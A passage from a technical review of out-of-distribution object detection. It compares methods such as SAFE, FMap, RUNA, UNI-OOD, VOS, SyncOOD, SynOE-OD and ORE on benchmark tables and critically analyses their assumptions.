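The small network never sees an unknown object during training. An altered image of a horse still shows a known object, and may look unchanged to a person. The method therefore works only if unknown objects disturb the four layers in a similar way to the noise. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC on the 2022 benchmark, with SAFE's results averaged over five runs. RegNetX is another backbone with four layers of the required kind.

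| Score | VOC detector, COCO | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD100K detector, COCO | BDD100K detector, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ResNet-50 | 56.9% / 83.7% | 58.7% / 83.0% | 60.1% / 77.5% | 55.0% / 79.6% |
| SAFE, ResNet-50 | 47.4% / 80.3% | 20.1% / 92.3% | 32.6% / 89.0% | 16.0% / 94.6% |
| SAFE, RegNetX | 36.3% / 87.0% | 17.7% / 94.4% | 21.7% / 93.9% | 14.0% / 96.0% |

SAFE is far better than energy on three of the four combinations. With VOC and COCO, the ResNet-50 version of SAFE has a lower FPR95 than energy, but its AUROC is lower than that of both energy and plain MSP.

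On the VOC detector, SAFE's FPR95 is 47% when the unknown objects come from COCO and 20% when they come from OpenImages. Energy's FPR95 is similar for both, at 57% and 59%. Early layers respond strongly to fine texture and noise, so part of SAFE's success on OpenImages may come from how that collection's pictures were taken or compressed. The benchmark can't rule this out, because its known and unknown boxes always come from different collections.

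Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the choice of these four layers matters. With the VOC detector and OpenImages, the four layers gave an FPR95 of 20%, compared with 27% for all 60 convolutional layers and 66% for 16 other layers chosen at random. With COCO, the four layers gave 47.4% and all 60 gave 48.6%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 3.8 points between SAFE's runs. The selection is clearly better than a random one, but its main benefit may be that the small network needs fewer weights, since their number grows with the square of the number of input features.

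SAFE also depends on the noise strength, $\varepsilon$, which must be large enough to leave something to learn but small enough not to destroy the picture. With ResNet-50, values between 4 and 8 worked well on all four combinations.

Preparing SAFE requires computing a gradient once for every training image. In use, it reuses feature maps that the detector has already computed and runs a small network for each box, so it does not need to run the detector again, unlike dropout sampling. Some newer methods also leave the detector frozen. For example, *Learning Latent Concepts for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects* combines a box's features with a few "concepts" that a separate module extracts from the whole image.

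### Box Abstraction Monitors

Box Abstraction Monitors use a range check instead of a distance. The method groups the feature vectors of known objects into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of each feature in every cluster. These ranges form a box in feature space, which is unrelated to the box drawn on the image. A new object counts as known if its vector lies inside at least one box.

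In the two-feature example, the horses might range from 0 to 8 in the first feature and from 0 to 2 in the second. The unusual horse at (7, 1) passes because it is within both ranges, while the moose at (4, 3) fails because its second feature is above 2.

Several boxes per class can fit the data more closely than one. Suppose one cluster of horses covers 0 to 2 in the first feature and 0 to 1 in the second, while another covers 6 to 8 in the first and 3 to 4 in the second. Two separate boxes would exclude the moose that a single box around both clusters would include.

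The check is fast, with two comparisons per feature for each box, but strict ranges can reject many known objects when there are many features. If a new horse has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the range on each of 1,000 independent features, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one check. The ranges therefore need a margin, but a wider margin also admits more unknown objects. Like the distance-based scores, the monitor can only check objects that the detector has already boxed.

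### One-stage detectors

Faster R-CNN computes a feature vector for each proposal, and DETR-type detectors have one for each query. YOLOv8 has no such vector, because it is fully convolutional and predicts boxes and classes directly from the positions of a feature map.

One-stage detectors also make predictions on several grids, with fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. Each grid has its own layers, so a distant car and a nearby car may get feature vectors of different lengths. Even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one vector may not mean the same thing as the tenth number in the other.

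Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*, deal with this by treating every grid separately. Their method, FMap, cuts the region under each finished box out of the feature map that produced it. It collects these features for all correct predictions on the training images and clusters them separately for each class and grid. The average of each cluster becomes a reference point, or centroid. For a new box with predicted class $\hat c$ on grid $g$, the score is the distance $d$ from the box's features $f$ to the closest centroid $q_j$ of that class and grid:

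$$D_{\text{FMap}} = \min_j\; d\big(f,\; q_j^{\,g,\hat c}\big)$$

FMap uses several centroids per class, so it does not assume, as the Mahalanobis score does, that each class forms a single cluster. But it compares a box only with the centroids of its predicted class. If the detector mistakes a horse for a cow, the box may be far from every cow centroid and get flagged as unknown, even though horse is a known class.

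FMap also sets a separate threshold for each class and grid. With 20 classes and three grids, that makes 60 thresholds, and some combinations, such as a bus on the grid for small objects, will be rare. If a combination has only 20 correct predictions, a threshold that keeps 95% of them rejects one, so a single unusual prediction can shift the threshold considerably.

Distances become less informative when there are many features, because most vectors end up about equally far apart. Martinez-Seras and colleagues therefore also train a small mapping for each grid that reduces the number of dimensions while keeping the known classes apart. This probably helps distinguish known classes from very different objects. But the mapping is trained only to separate the known classes, so it could discard the feature that distinguishes a moose from a horse.

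Extracting features from one-stage detectors seems worthwhile, since the nearest-neighbour score had a clearly lower FPR95 than MSP or energy in Wu and colleagues' tests on YOLO.

Because such scores depend on the detector's own boxes, Martinez-Seras and colleagues add a way of proposing further boxes from the same features, without any retraining:

1. Take the feature map with the finest resolution and merge its channels into one map that shows where the network responds strongly.
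2. Apply one or more thresholds to this map and draw a box around each connected region that remains.
3. Measure the distance $d_c$ from each new box's features to the closest centroid of every known class $c$.
4. Divide each distance by their sum to get shares $d_c^*$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} d_c^*\,\log_C d_c^*$$

5. Keep the boxes with the lowest entropy.

The entropy is 1 when a box is equally far from all $C$ classes and lower when the distances differ. It depends only on the ratios between the distances, so distances of 1, 4 and 5 give the same entropy, 0.86, as distances of 10, 40 and 50. Regions that resemble one known class much more than the others therefore rank higher. A moose that looks rather like a horse would rank high, but a fallen mattress that is about equally far from every class would rank low, perhaps alongside patches of empty road.

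Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested their methods on two small subsets of COCO with extra labels for unknown objects, so the results also reflect objects that the detector did not draw a box around. Combining FMap with logit-based scores worked better than using the logit-based scores alone, which suggests that the errors of the two kinds of score only partly overlap.

### RUNA and a second model's features

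All of these methods rely on a network trained to tell known classes apart. The network may lack the features that distinguish a moose from a horse if its training didn't require them. *RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the detector to draw the boxes but takes the features from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space.

RUNA uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One receives only the part of the image inside the box. The other receives the whole image with a slightly blurred background, so that the surroundings remain visible but the object stands out. RUNA averages the two outputs, applies a final projection layer and compares the resulting vector $v$ with the text vector $t_i$ of each known class, obtained from a phrase such as "a photo of a horse". The score is the highest cosine similarity:

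$$S_{\text{RUNA}}(x,b) = \max_{i\le K}\, \cos\big(v(x,b),\, t_i\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues also tried summing the similarities, which failed on VOC because CLIP's similarities differ little between matching and non-matching pairs. Suppose a horse has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" and 0.20 to each of the other 19 classes, while a moose has 0.21 to all 20. The sum is 4.10 for the horse and 4.20 for the moose, so the moose wrongly scores higher. Taking the maximum instead ranks them correctly. The sum of all logits in a multi-label classifier fails for the same reason.

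The third option was a softmax over the similarities. Unlike the maximum, a softmax discards the overall level of the similarities, however they are scaled. Zhang and colleagues were therefore not quite right when they inferred, from the softmax working better with stronger scaling, that the largest similarity decides the score in the limit.

RUNA adapts CLIP to a dataset by fine-tuning the projection layer for the cropped image on ten labelled boxes per known class (200 boxes for VOC and 100 for BDD100K). The table shows each part's contribution in FPR95.

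| Image given to CLIP | Fine-tuned | VOC detector, COCO | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD100K detector, COCO | BDD100K detector, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | No | 55.3% | 42.8% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Whole image only | No | 52.5% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 31.8% |
| Both | No | 51.4% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 29.4% |
| Box only | Yes | 34.3% | 30.8% | 22.1% | 15.7% |
| Both | Yes | 30.7% | 26.1% | 16.9% | 10.0% |

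The full version has a lower FPR95 than SAFE with the same backbone on every combination except VOC with OpenImages, where SAFE reaches 20.1%. Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning on a few boxes, and fine-tuning on the whole dataset helped little more.

Without fine-tuning, the whole image is much more useful than the box on BDD100K, but only slightly more useful on VOC. Context can help identify a small or partly hidden object. On BDD100K, the whole image also shows whether the picture is a street scene taken from a car, which is almost enough by itself to separate known from unknown boxes in this benchmark. In the street photograph with three cars and a moose, all four boxes have the same surroundings, so the whole-image part of the score would contribute much less. The benchmark deliberately excludes such mixed images, and RUNA's advantage might shrink on them.

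RUNA is also slow for use in a vehicle. Processing one image with a single encoder took 84 milliseconds, and ten images, such as the crops from ten boxes, took 410 milliseconds. The largest version of CLIP that Zhang and colleagues tried took 4.7 seconds for ten images and lowered FPR95 by only one or two points.

Even a score that greatly improves FPR95 may flag few additional unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues found that the ordinary BDD100K detector boxed 5% of the unknown objects in COCO images. At that rate, it would box about 50 out of 1,000. If the benchmark's FPR95 values applied to these boxes, energy would flag 20 of them and RUNA about 42. Both would miss the 950 objects that the detector did not box.

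### UNI-OOD

*UNI-OOD* (CVPR 2026) keeps RUNA's basic approach but uses more detail and context. RUNA reduces the crop and the whole image to one vector each. UNI-OOD also uses the vectors that CLIP computes for small patches of the image, giving more weight to patches that receive more attention inside CLIP and that match the text for the object's class.

A second pair of encoders handles the background, with the object masked out. Attention from the object to the background determines which surroundings count, and is meant to keep useful context, such as a road under a car, and suppress misleading associations. UNI-OOD also represents the other objects in the background by their class names. At test time the correct names are unknown, so it uses a weighted mixture of all known class names instead. Training on the ten boxes per class updates only small added networks and leaves CLIP frozen.

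The following FPR95 values for the later method come from a third-party summary of *UNI-OOD*.

| Detector's known classes, unknown images | RUNA, original results | RUNA, in the UNI-OOD comparison | UNI-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, COCO | 30.7% | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| VOC, OpenImages | 26.1% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| BDD100K, COCO | 16.9% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 10.0% | 8.6% | 3.7% |

RUNA's figures are 1.4 to 3.7 points better in the newer comparison, so comparing the two papers directly would overstate UNI-OOD's lead. UNI-OOD's handling of the background matters a great deal. With BDD100K and OpenImages, replacing the weighted mixture of class names with a simple average raised FPR95 from 3.7% to 8.6%, about the same as RUNA's. Using a comma-separated list of names raised it to 12.7%. The result may therefore depend on the scene as well as the object, as with RUNA.

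UNI-OOD can also score whole images. It treats an image with one object as a special case and finds that object with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector. On ImageNet, its average FPR95 was 15.9%, compared with 26.6% for RUNA. The summary lists dependence on OWLv2's boxes as a limitation, since UNI-OOD cannot score an object that OWLv2 misses.

### Has the second model already seen the unknown objects?

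CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned images, which almost certainly included zebras, elephants and laptops. These objects are unknown only in that the detector's class list omits them. Although RUNA compares images only with the names of known classes, CLIP's training images of zebras and horses had different captions, which encouraged its image encoder to represent the two animals differently. The same concern applied to Montoya and colleagues' pre-trained RT-DETR.

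These scores can still be useful if a robot can run CLIP alongside its detector, since many of the objects it meets will be common ones that CLIP has learned about. But the results don't show how well these methods recognise an object that is new to both models, such as unusual machinery or broken cargo on a road. They also don't show that comparing features with text is a better scoring rule than SAFE's, because RUNA has had far more training data.

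Earlier exposure alone is not enough, however. CLIP, without fine-tuning and with only the box as input, reached an AUROC of 69% to 71% on the BDD100K detector's boxes, while the energy score computed from the detector's own logits reached 77% to 80%.

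## Training the detector with examples of unknowns

Any score computed from a detector depends on what the detector learned in training. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces overconfidence to the usual training objective, which minimises errors on known data on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same distribution. If no training image contains anything like a moose, two detectors can have the same training loss and still produce very different logits for a moose.

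The last layer adds to the problem because, apart from constant offsets, multiplying a box's features by ten multiplies every logit by ten. If a feature vector $h$ produces logits of 1 for horse, 0 for cow and 0 for sheep, the MSP is 0.58 and the energy is 1.55. At $10h$, the MSP is 0.9999 and the energy is 10, even if $10h$ is far from every training object. Using three artificial clusters of points, Du and colleagues also show that a softmax classifier is highly confident in regions far from all three.

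Outlier exposure trains a model with examples of unknowns by adding a loss term that is large when the model treats those examples as known. EDGE used it for multi-label classifiers, with a collection of real images as the unknowns. An object detector ideally needs examples of unknown objects in ordinary scenes, with a box around each object. These are hard to collect, so most methods create them artificially.

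### Virtual outlier synthesis

VOS, the method that Du and colleagues published with the 2022 benchmark, creates feature vectors instead of images.

1. The detector trains normally for the first two thirds of the schedule, so that the features of the known classes have time to separate.
2. VOS stores recent feature vectors for each class, up to 1,000 on VOC and 300 on BDD100K. From these it computes the same class means $\mu_k$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$ as the Mahalanobis score, and it keeps updating them as training continues.
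3. For each class, it draws 10,000 random vectors from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance and keeps the least likely one. This is the virtual outlier $v$. Low likelihood under a Gaussian means a large Mahalanobis distance, so the rule amounts to requiring, for some cut-off $c$,

$$(v-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu_k) > c$$

4. The last layer converts $v$ into logits, and VOS computes the weighted energy score $S$ from them, as it does for real boxes.
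5. A small network $g$ turns the energy score into a probability that the object is known:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(S)}}$$

6. The extra loss is low when $p$ is high for known objects and low for virtual outliers:

$$L_{\text{unc}} = -\underset{\text{known}}{\text{mean}}\,\log p \;-\; \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\,\log(1-p)$$

VOS multiplies this loss by 0.1 and adds it to the detector's usual losses for classes and box positions. An outlier with $p = 0.8$ adds 1.61 to the second term, while one with $p = 0.1$ adds only 0.11. After training, $p$ is the OOD score.

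The learned class weight $w_k$ adds $\log w_k$ to the logit of class $k$ in the energy score, since $w_k e^{f_k} = e^{f_k + \log w_k}$. A weight of 2, for example, adds 0.69. The logits used for classification don't change. On BDD100K, the weights followed the number of training objects per class. Fixing all the weights at 1 raised FPR95 by about four points on VOC and five on BDD100K.

### What VOS improves

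The table gives FPR95 and AUROC on the 2022 benchmark, averaged over three training runs.

| Known classes | Unknown images | VOS, ResNet-50 | VOS, RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 47.53% / 88.70% | 47.77% / 89.00% |
| VOC | OpenImages | 51.33% / 85.23% | 48.33% / 87.59% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 44.27% / 86.87% | 36.61% / 89.08% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 35.54% / 88.52% | 27.24% / 92.13% |

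With COCO as the unknown data, energy scores on the ordinary ResNet-50 detector had an FPR95 of 57% when the known data was VOC and 60% when it was BDD100K. VOS is clearly better and does not reduce accuracy on known classes. But on BDD100K it beats CSI, the best earlier method in the comparison, by only 1.5 to 2.8 points, and its results had a standard deviation of about two points between runs. CSI also changes the training, by adding a task with rotated images.

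The whole detector doesn't necessarily need retraining. SAFE leaves it frozen, and with VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown data, it has about the same FPR95 as VOS, though a much lower AUROC. With BDD100K as the known data instead, SAFE does considerably better, with an FPR95 of 33% against 44% for VOS. But SAFE also trains a small network on artificial examples, so both methods learn to separate known objects from such examples. They differ mainly in where the examples come from and which part of the system learns from them.

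The weight of the extra loss needs to be chosen carefully, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered mean average precision from 48.7% to 36.4% and raised FPR95 to 99% on the images used for tuning.

### Other ways of making outliers

Du and colleagues compared VOS with other sources of outliers, using VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown. The energy score had an AUROC of 83.7% when the detector was trained without any outliers.

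| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) | 83.7% |
| Blends of known objects | 61.2–64.0% |
| Features of known objects plus noise | 66.7–68.0% |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% |
| Random background proposals | 66.0% |
| Proposals with a high background probability | 77.3% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

Most of these outliers made the detector worse than using no outliers. A plausible reason for the poor results with background proposals is that a proposal covering only part of a horse can count as background. The extra loss then trains the detector to give low scores to features that also occur in horses. Similarly, adding noise to the features of a real horse may produce a vector that still belongs to a horse.

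Using pure noise as the outliers, with no information about individual classes, gives nearly half of VOS's gain over the energy score. The rest presumably comes from placing the outliers closer to the known classes.

Du and colleagues also tried training the last layer to recognise virtual outliers as an extra class. FPR95 rose to 65.3% on VOC and 53.0% on BDD100K, and accuracy on the known classes fell slightly.

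### Are the features really Gaussian?

Du and colleagues' evidence for the Gaussian assumption is a two-dimensional map of the features of ten VOC classes, where the classes form separate clusters. Such a map gives little information about the shape of each class's distribution, and they report no test of normality.

The Gaussian assumption can't be exactly right, because a standard Faster R-CNN sets negative values to zero before the last layer, while a Gaussian includes them. The Mahalanobis score, which uses the same Gaussians, was also barely better than chance on the ordinary VOC detector.

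VOS can put outliers in the wrong places if it assumes the wrong shape for a class. If a class forms several clusters, VOS creates no outliers in the gaps between them. The same clustering is the suspected problem with the Mahalanobis score. An outlier from the edge of the horse class could also fall among the features of cows, because VOS checks its likelihood only under the class that produced it.

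The word "edge" is also misleading when there are many features. In one dimension, the least likely of 10,000 random values lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, while a typical value lies 0.7 away. With the detector's 1,024 features, a typical random vector has a Mahalanobis distance of 32 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 has a distance of about 34.7. If the Gaussian were accurate, a virtual outlier would be only 8% further out than the feature vector of an ordinary horse.

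In a test on VOC images with added speckle noise, FPR95 was 55% when keeping only the least likely vector per class, 70% with the 4 least likely, 60% with 8 and 76% with 10. Du and colleagues conclude that keeping fewer is better, but FPR95 does not rise steadily with the number kept, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also have a large effect.

VOS works, so the Gaussian evidently need not be accurate, but a better model of the features may still help. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) lists two later methods that generate feature vectors, one with a variational autoencoder and the other with a diffusion model. Both can represent more complicated distributions than a Gaussian can. With COCO as the unknown data, their FPR95 is 41% to 42% on VOC, compared with 48% for VOS, and 31% to 32% on BDD100K, compared with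 44%. The methods may differ from VOS in other ways, so the Gaussian is only a likely cause of the gap.

### Painting unknown objects into photographs

SyncOOD, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, creates outliers as images.

1. GPT-4 suggests objects that are similar in size and setting to a known class but don't belong to any. For "person", the suggestions include mannequin, scarecrow and puppet.
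2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, replaces a known object in a training photograph with one of these and leaves the surroundings unchanged.
3. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, provides a tighter box. SyncOOD discards the example if this box differs too much from the original.
4. SyncOOD compares the detector's features of the new object with those of the object it replaced. It rejects pairs that are very similar, which are often failed edits, and pairs that are very different, which are often distorted images.
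5. A small network learns to separate the features of real known objects from those of generated objects, while the detector stays frozen.

With COCO as the unknown data, an ordinary Faster R-CNN has an FPR95 of 36.4% when VOC is the known data and 22.7% when BDD100K is. With OpenImages as the unknown data, FPR95 is about 13% for both. However, AUROC for VOC against COCO is 86.5%, slightly below VOS's 88.7%.

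The most informative comparison is between SyncOOD and SAFE, because both train a small network on the same kind of multi-layer features. On the same VOC detector, replacing SAFE's noisy images with generated objects lowered FPR95 from 50.9% to 36.4% with COCO and from 23.6% to 13.3% with OpenImages, so the choice of training examples matters a great deal.

The scene around the unknown objects also matters. When Liu and colleagues generated separate pictures of the same objects instead of painting them into street or indoor scenes, FPR95 with COCO rose to 52.0%. A network can tell separate pictures from the training photographs by their background and composition, without learning much about the objects. Painting the objects into existing scenes removes most of these clues.

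Stable Diffusion may leave traces in the pixels of the objects it paints. Only the unknown objects have these traces, so the detector could use them as another clue to tell unknown objects from known ones. Painting new horses over old ones and labelling them "known" would be a useful control, because some known objects would then have the traces too. The traces cannot explain all of the gain, since the test photographs are real and have none.

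### "Unknown" as an extra class

VOS and SyncOOD still score only the boxes that the detector draws. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) instead train the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects and assign them to a separate class. Their method, SynOE-OD, starts with 90 objects that ChatGPT listed as unusual in a street, such as giraffes, sofas and crates. Stable Diffusion then paints these objects over known ones or onto empty road.

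Grounding DINO then checks each edit. If it finds the intended object, it supplies an accurate box. If Stable Diffusion has only replaced the old car with another car, SynOE-OD restores the original image and label. If there is no object, SynOE-OD drops the box. For NuImages, a set of driving scenes with seven known classes in these experiments, this produced 15,604 unknown objects alongside 82,197 known ones.

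Ilyas and colleagues compared three detectors trained on NuImages. The table lists recall and then precision for unknown objects, calculated from the published counts. For the detector trained only on known classes, every box counted as a prediction of "unknown", whatever its label.

| Unknown objects | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% / 50% | 2.9% / 48% | 85.2% / 50% |
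| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% / 6% | 39.8% / 11% | 57.3% / 26% |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% / 12% | 17.3% / 27% | 64.6% / 33% |

On RoadObstacle, which contains mostly small obstacles on the road ahead, VOS found 16 of 557 objects and SynOE-OD found 474. VOS's virtual outliers enter the network only at the last layer, so they do not train the region proposal network to recognize unknown objects. On RoadAnomaly, the detector trained only on known classes had slightly higher recall than SynOE-OD, but it produced 6,772 false boxes, compared with 1,222 for SynOE-OD.

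The additional class works here even though it harmed VOS in Du and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that a painted object trains the whole detector, including the part that proposes boxes, whereas a virtual outlier trains only the last layer.

The OoDIS benchmark requires accurate boxes around anomalies in street scenes. SynOE-OD's best average precision was 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the best earlier method, an open-vocabulary detector. These SynOE-OD results come from two different detectors, but even the smallest version, with a ResNet-50, beat the earlier method on all three sets.

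Training with the painted objects lowered mean average precision on known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. Most of the drop came from rare classes such as bicycles and trailers, some of which Stable Diffusion had painted over. Using only a quarter of the painted objects reduced the drop to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

One of the experiments confirms that a detector learns to ignore unlabelled objects in its training images. When Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 painted objects in the images but removed their labels, average precision on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% with one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% with another.

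*Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) also uses diffusion models to create unknown objects as images, so researchers can inspect the outliers when the detector fails. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it trains Faster R-CNN's region proposal network on these objects but reserves the final classifier and box regression for known classes, because an additional class might not generalise. SynOE-OD's results on real obstacles are evidence against that concern, at least for street scenes.

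### Unknown objects as background

Wu and colleagues have the opposite aim. They fine-tune the detector on objects that resemble the known classes and treat those objects as background, so that it stops mislabelling them. A language model suggests suitable categories, and about 2,000 images come from Caltech 256, a collection of pictures of single objects. The loss is the usual one on known data plus a weighted term for the new images:

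$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda L_{\text{similar}}$$

Every confident box on one of the new images increases the second term of the loss. YOLOv10 and RT-DETR use this loss directly. For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues freeze the feature layers, retrain the region proposal network and the final classifier, and penalise mistakes on the new images ten times as heavily as those on known data.

The test used 1,000 images of objects similar to the known classes and 1,000 images of other objects or empty backgrounds. None of the images should contain a known class, so every box with a known label counts as an error. The numbers in the table are totals over both sets. In the columns with a filter, a nearest-neighbour score is used to relabel suspicious boxes as unknown, and the second number is how many boxes were relabelled.

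| Detector and known classes | Original | Original with filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 / 769 | 457 | 194 / 263 |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 / 633 | 218 | 127 / 91 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 / 1,652 | 1,797 | 963 / 834 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 / 2,095 | 636 | 374 / 262 |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 / 1,256 | 1,930 | 856 / 1,074 |
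| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 / 1,705 | 1,393 | 765 / 628 |

Fine-tuning alone removes between 48% and 85% of the errors. In the abstract, a 91% reduction for YOLO on BDD100K is attributed to fine-tuning, but that figure includes the filter's effect, and fine-tuning alone achieves 84%. Fine-tuning removes many more errors than the filter on BDD100K, but about the same number on VOC with Faster R-CNN. For YOLO, fine-tuning lowers mean average precision on known classes by about one percentage point.

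The fine-tuned detector no longer reports many of the unknown objects that the original detector mislabelled, so the filter cannot flag them. The second numbers in the table show this. With YOLO on BDD100K, the filter flags 633 boxes as unknown before fine-tuning and only 91 afterwards. Some of the lost boxes may have been on empty background, but a drop this large means that the detector also stopped reporting many objects that the filter would have caught.

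In a car, a wrong label can be safer than no label. Before fine-tuning, detectors trained on BDD100K often labelled horses as pedestrians, and a car would probably brake in response. It cannot react to a horse that its detector doesn't report, unless another sensor detects it.

### Outliers in training and unknowns in use

A common objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every unknown object a detector will meet, so the detector may learn to recognise only the outliers chosen for training. Several experiments test this, with fairly encouraging results.

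SyncOOD removed every suggested concept that matched or resembled a class in the test data, so its gains cannot come from generating the test classes. Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect of such overlap by removing the 20 of their 90 outlier classes that also occurred in the test sets. This lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points with the ResNet-50 detector. With a fine-tuned Grounding DINO, it lowered average precision by 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but removing 20 classes that did not occur in the test sets lowered it by 4.1 points there. The variety of the outlier classes therefore seems to matter about as much as whether they include the test classes.

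The 20 overlapping classes included nine kinds of road debris, such as tyres, crates and cardboard, apparently all the debris on the list. Without the 20 classes, the ResNet-50 detector trained mostly on painted animals and household objects, yet its average precision on RoadObstacle was 47.2%, compared with 48.7% for the full list. This is good evidence that a detector can learn something more general than the listed classes. The test is weaker for animals, because dozens of other animals remained on the list and the detector's initial weights came from training on COCO, which has labelled sheep, cows and elephants.

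Wu and colleagues varied how closely their training objects resembled the known classes. They ranked candidate categories by the CLIP similarity between their names and those of the known classes, then compared the three closest to each known class with the three furthest from it. The table gives the number of boxes that a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K labeled as known classes in each set of unknown images.

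| Fine-tuning images | Similar unknowns | Other unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 574 |
| Three furthest categories | 226 | 108 |
| Three closest categories | 143 | 60 |

Even the less suitable categories removed 71% and 81% of the errors. When the categories were ranked by CLIP's image features instead of their names, the closest and furthest gave nearly the same result on similar unknowns (233 and 239). This may be because fine-tuning corrects a general fault. Wu and colleagues found that the original YOLO often reported birds in front of trees because it responded to the foliage. Training on an image with foliage and no bird corrects this, whatever else the image shows. Some errors remained after fine-tuning, such as an offshore drilling platform labelled as a boat.

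When a detector is known to make a particular mistake, training it on examples of the actual unknown class still helps. Fine-tuning on 100 horse images reduced false pedestrian detections on the other 900 from over 1,000 to about 300. In a separate test with 200 horse images, errors fell by more than 80%.

Real outliers may not be much better than artificial ones. Du and colleagues trained a VOC detector with real unknown objects from OpenImages and measured an AUROC of 90.2% on COCO. Training with VOS's artificial outliers gave 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

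A change of camera or scene may be a bigger problem than new kinds of object. SynOE-OD does worst on RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web and often show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep. But SynOE-OD's training images contain at most three painted objects. Adding Cityscapes, which was recorded in the same country and with the same camera set-up as LostAndFound, raised average precision on LostAndFound by 3.3 and 4.3 points for two detectors but did not help the ResNet-50 version.

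Longer training can also make a detector worse at finding unknown objects. Over four passes through the data, SynOE-OD's average precision on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%, while accuracy on known classes kept rising. A developer who measures only accuracy on known classes would choose the version from the last pass, which is the worst of the four at finding unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings on the test sets themselves, which a developer without labelled unknown objects cannot do.

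## Detecting objects that belong to no known class

SynOE-OD needed thousands of painted objects to teach a detector an "unknown" class. Many methods instead learn from the unlabelled unknown objects already present in ordinary training photographs. These methods predict separately whether a region contains an object and which class the object belongs to, whereas a standard detector predicts both together. For a moose, they should predict that the region contains an object but that it belongs to none of the known classes.

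An open-set detector labels objects outside its known classes "unknown". *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) proposed open-world detection, in which people later name some of these unknown objects and the detector learns them as new classes without forgetting the old ones.

### Labels that the detector makes for itself

It is easy to give a classifier an extra output for "unknown", but the output needs training examples. Most methods use pseudo-labels, which the detector generates for regions that nobody annotated. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, do this with Faster R-CNN:

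1. The region proposal network trains as usual and gives every region an objectness score.
2. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores on labelled objects set a threshold, $\tau = \mu + \sigma$.
3. A region becomes an example of "unknown" if its objectness exceeds $\tau$ and it hardly overlaps any labelled box (an IoU of no more than 0.3).
4. The classifier trains on the known classes and these examples.
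5. Both networks then go through the same steps once more.

If labelled objects have a mean objectness of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.88. An unlabelled moose with a score of 0.91 becomes an example of "unknown", while one with a score of 0.70 remains background. The rule is strict, since only about 16% of the labelled objects would pass it if their scores were normally distributed.

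At inference, a box counts as unknown if "unknown" has the highest class score. It also counts as unknown if background has the highest score but the objectness is above $\tau$, which recovers some objects that the classifier would discard.

Pseudo-labels miss any unknown object that the region proposal network does not propose, and that network learned from the same photographs, in which an unlabelled moose counted as background. Heo, Park and Park (2026) add in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that this kind of selection often picks parts of known objects or real background. A detector that learns to label a horse's head "unknown" will then have trouble recognising horses.

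Fontanel and colleagues also applied MSP, energy and ODIN to the retrained detector's boxes and report that the scores benefited from the retraining. Unlike Du and colleagues, they kept ODIN's pixel change. They moved the pixels in the direction that raises the average log-probability of the top class over all regions, so they could use one altered image for every box. In the street photograph, that direction would be a compromise between the change that suits the three cars and the change that suits the moose.

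### ORE and its energy-based identifier

ORE, Joseph and colleagues' detector, is a Faster R-CNN that also uses pseudo-labels. Among the proposals that overlap no labelled object, it labels those with the highest objectness as unknown.

ORE then tries to keep the classes apart in feature space. It stores a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each known class and one for "unknown". For a box with features $f$ and class $c$, the extra loss is

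$$L = D(f, p_c) + \sum_{i \neq c} \max\big(0,\; \Delta - D(f, p_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance, $p_i$ the prototype of class $i$ and $\Delta$ the distance that the box should keep from other classes. With $\Delta = 10$, a horse at distance 2 from the horse prototype, 7 from cow and 12 from car has a loss of 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Training pulls it towards the horse prototype and away from cow, but ignores car.

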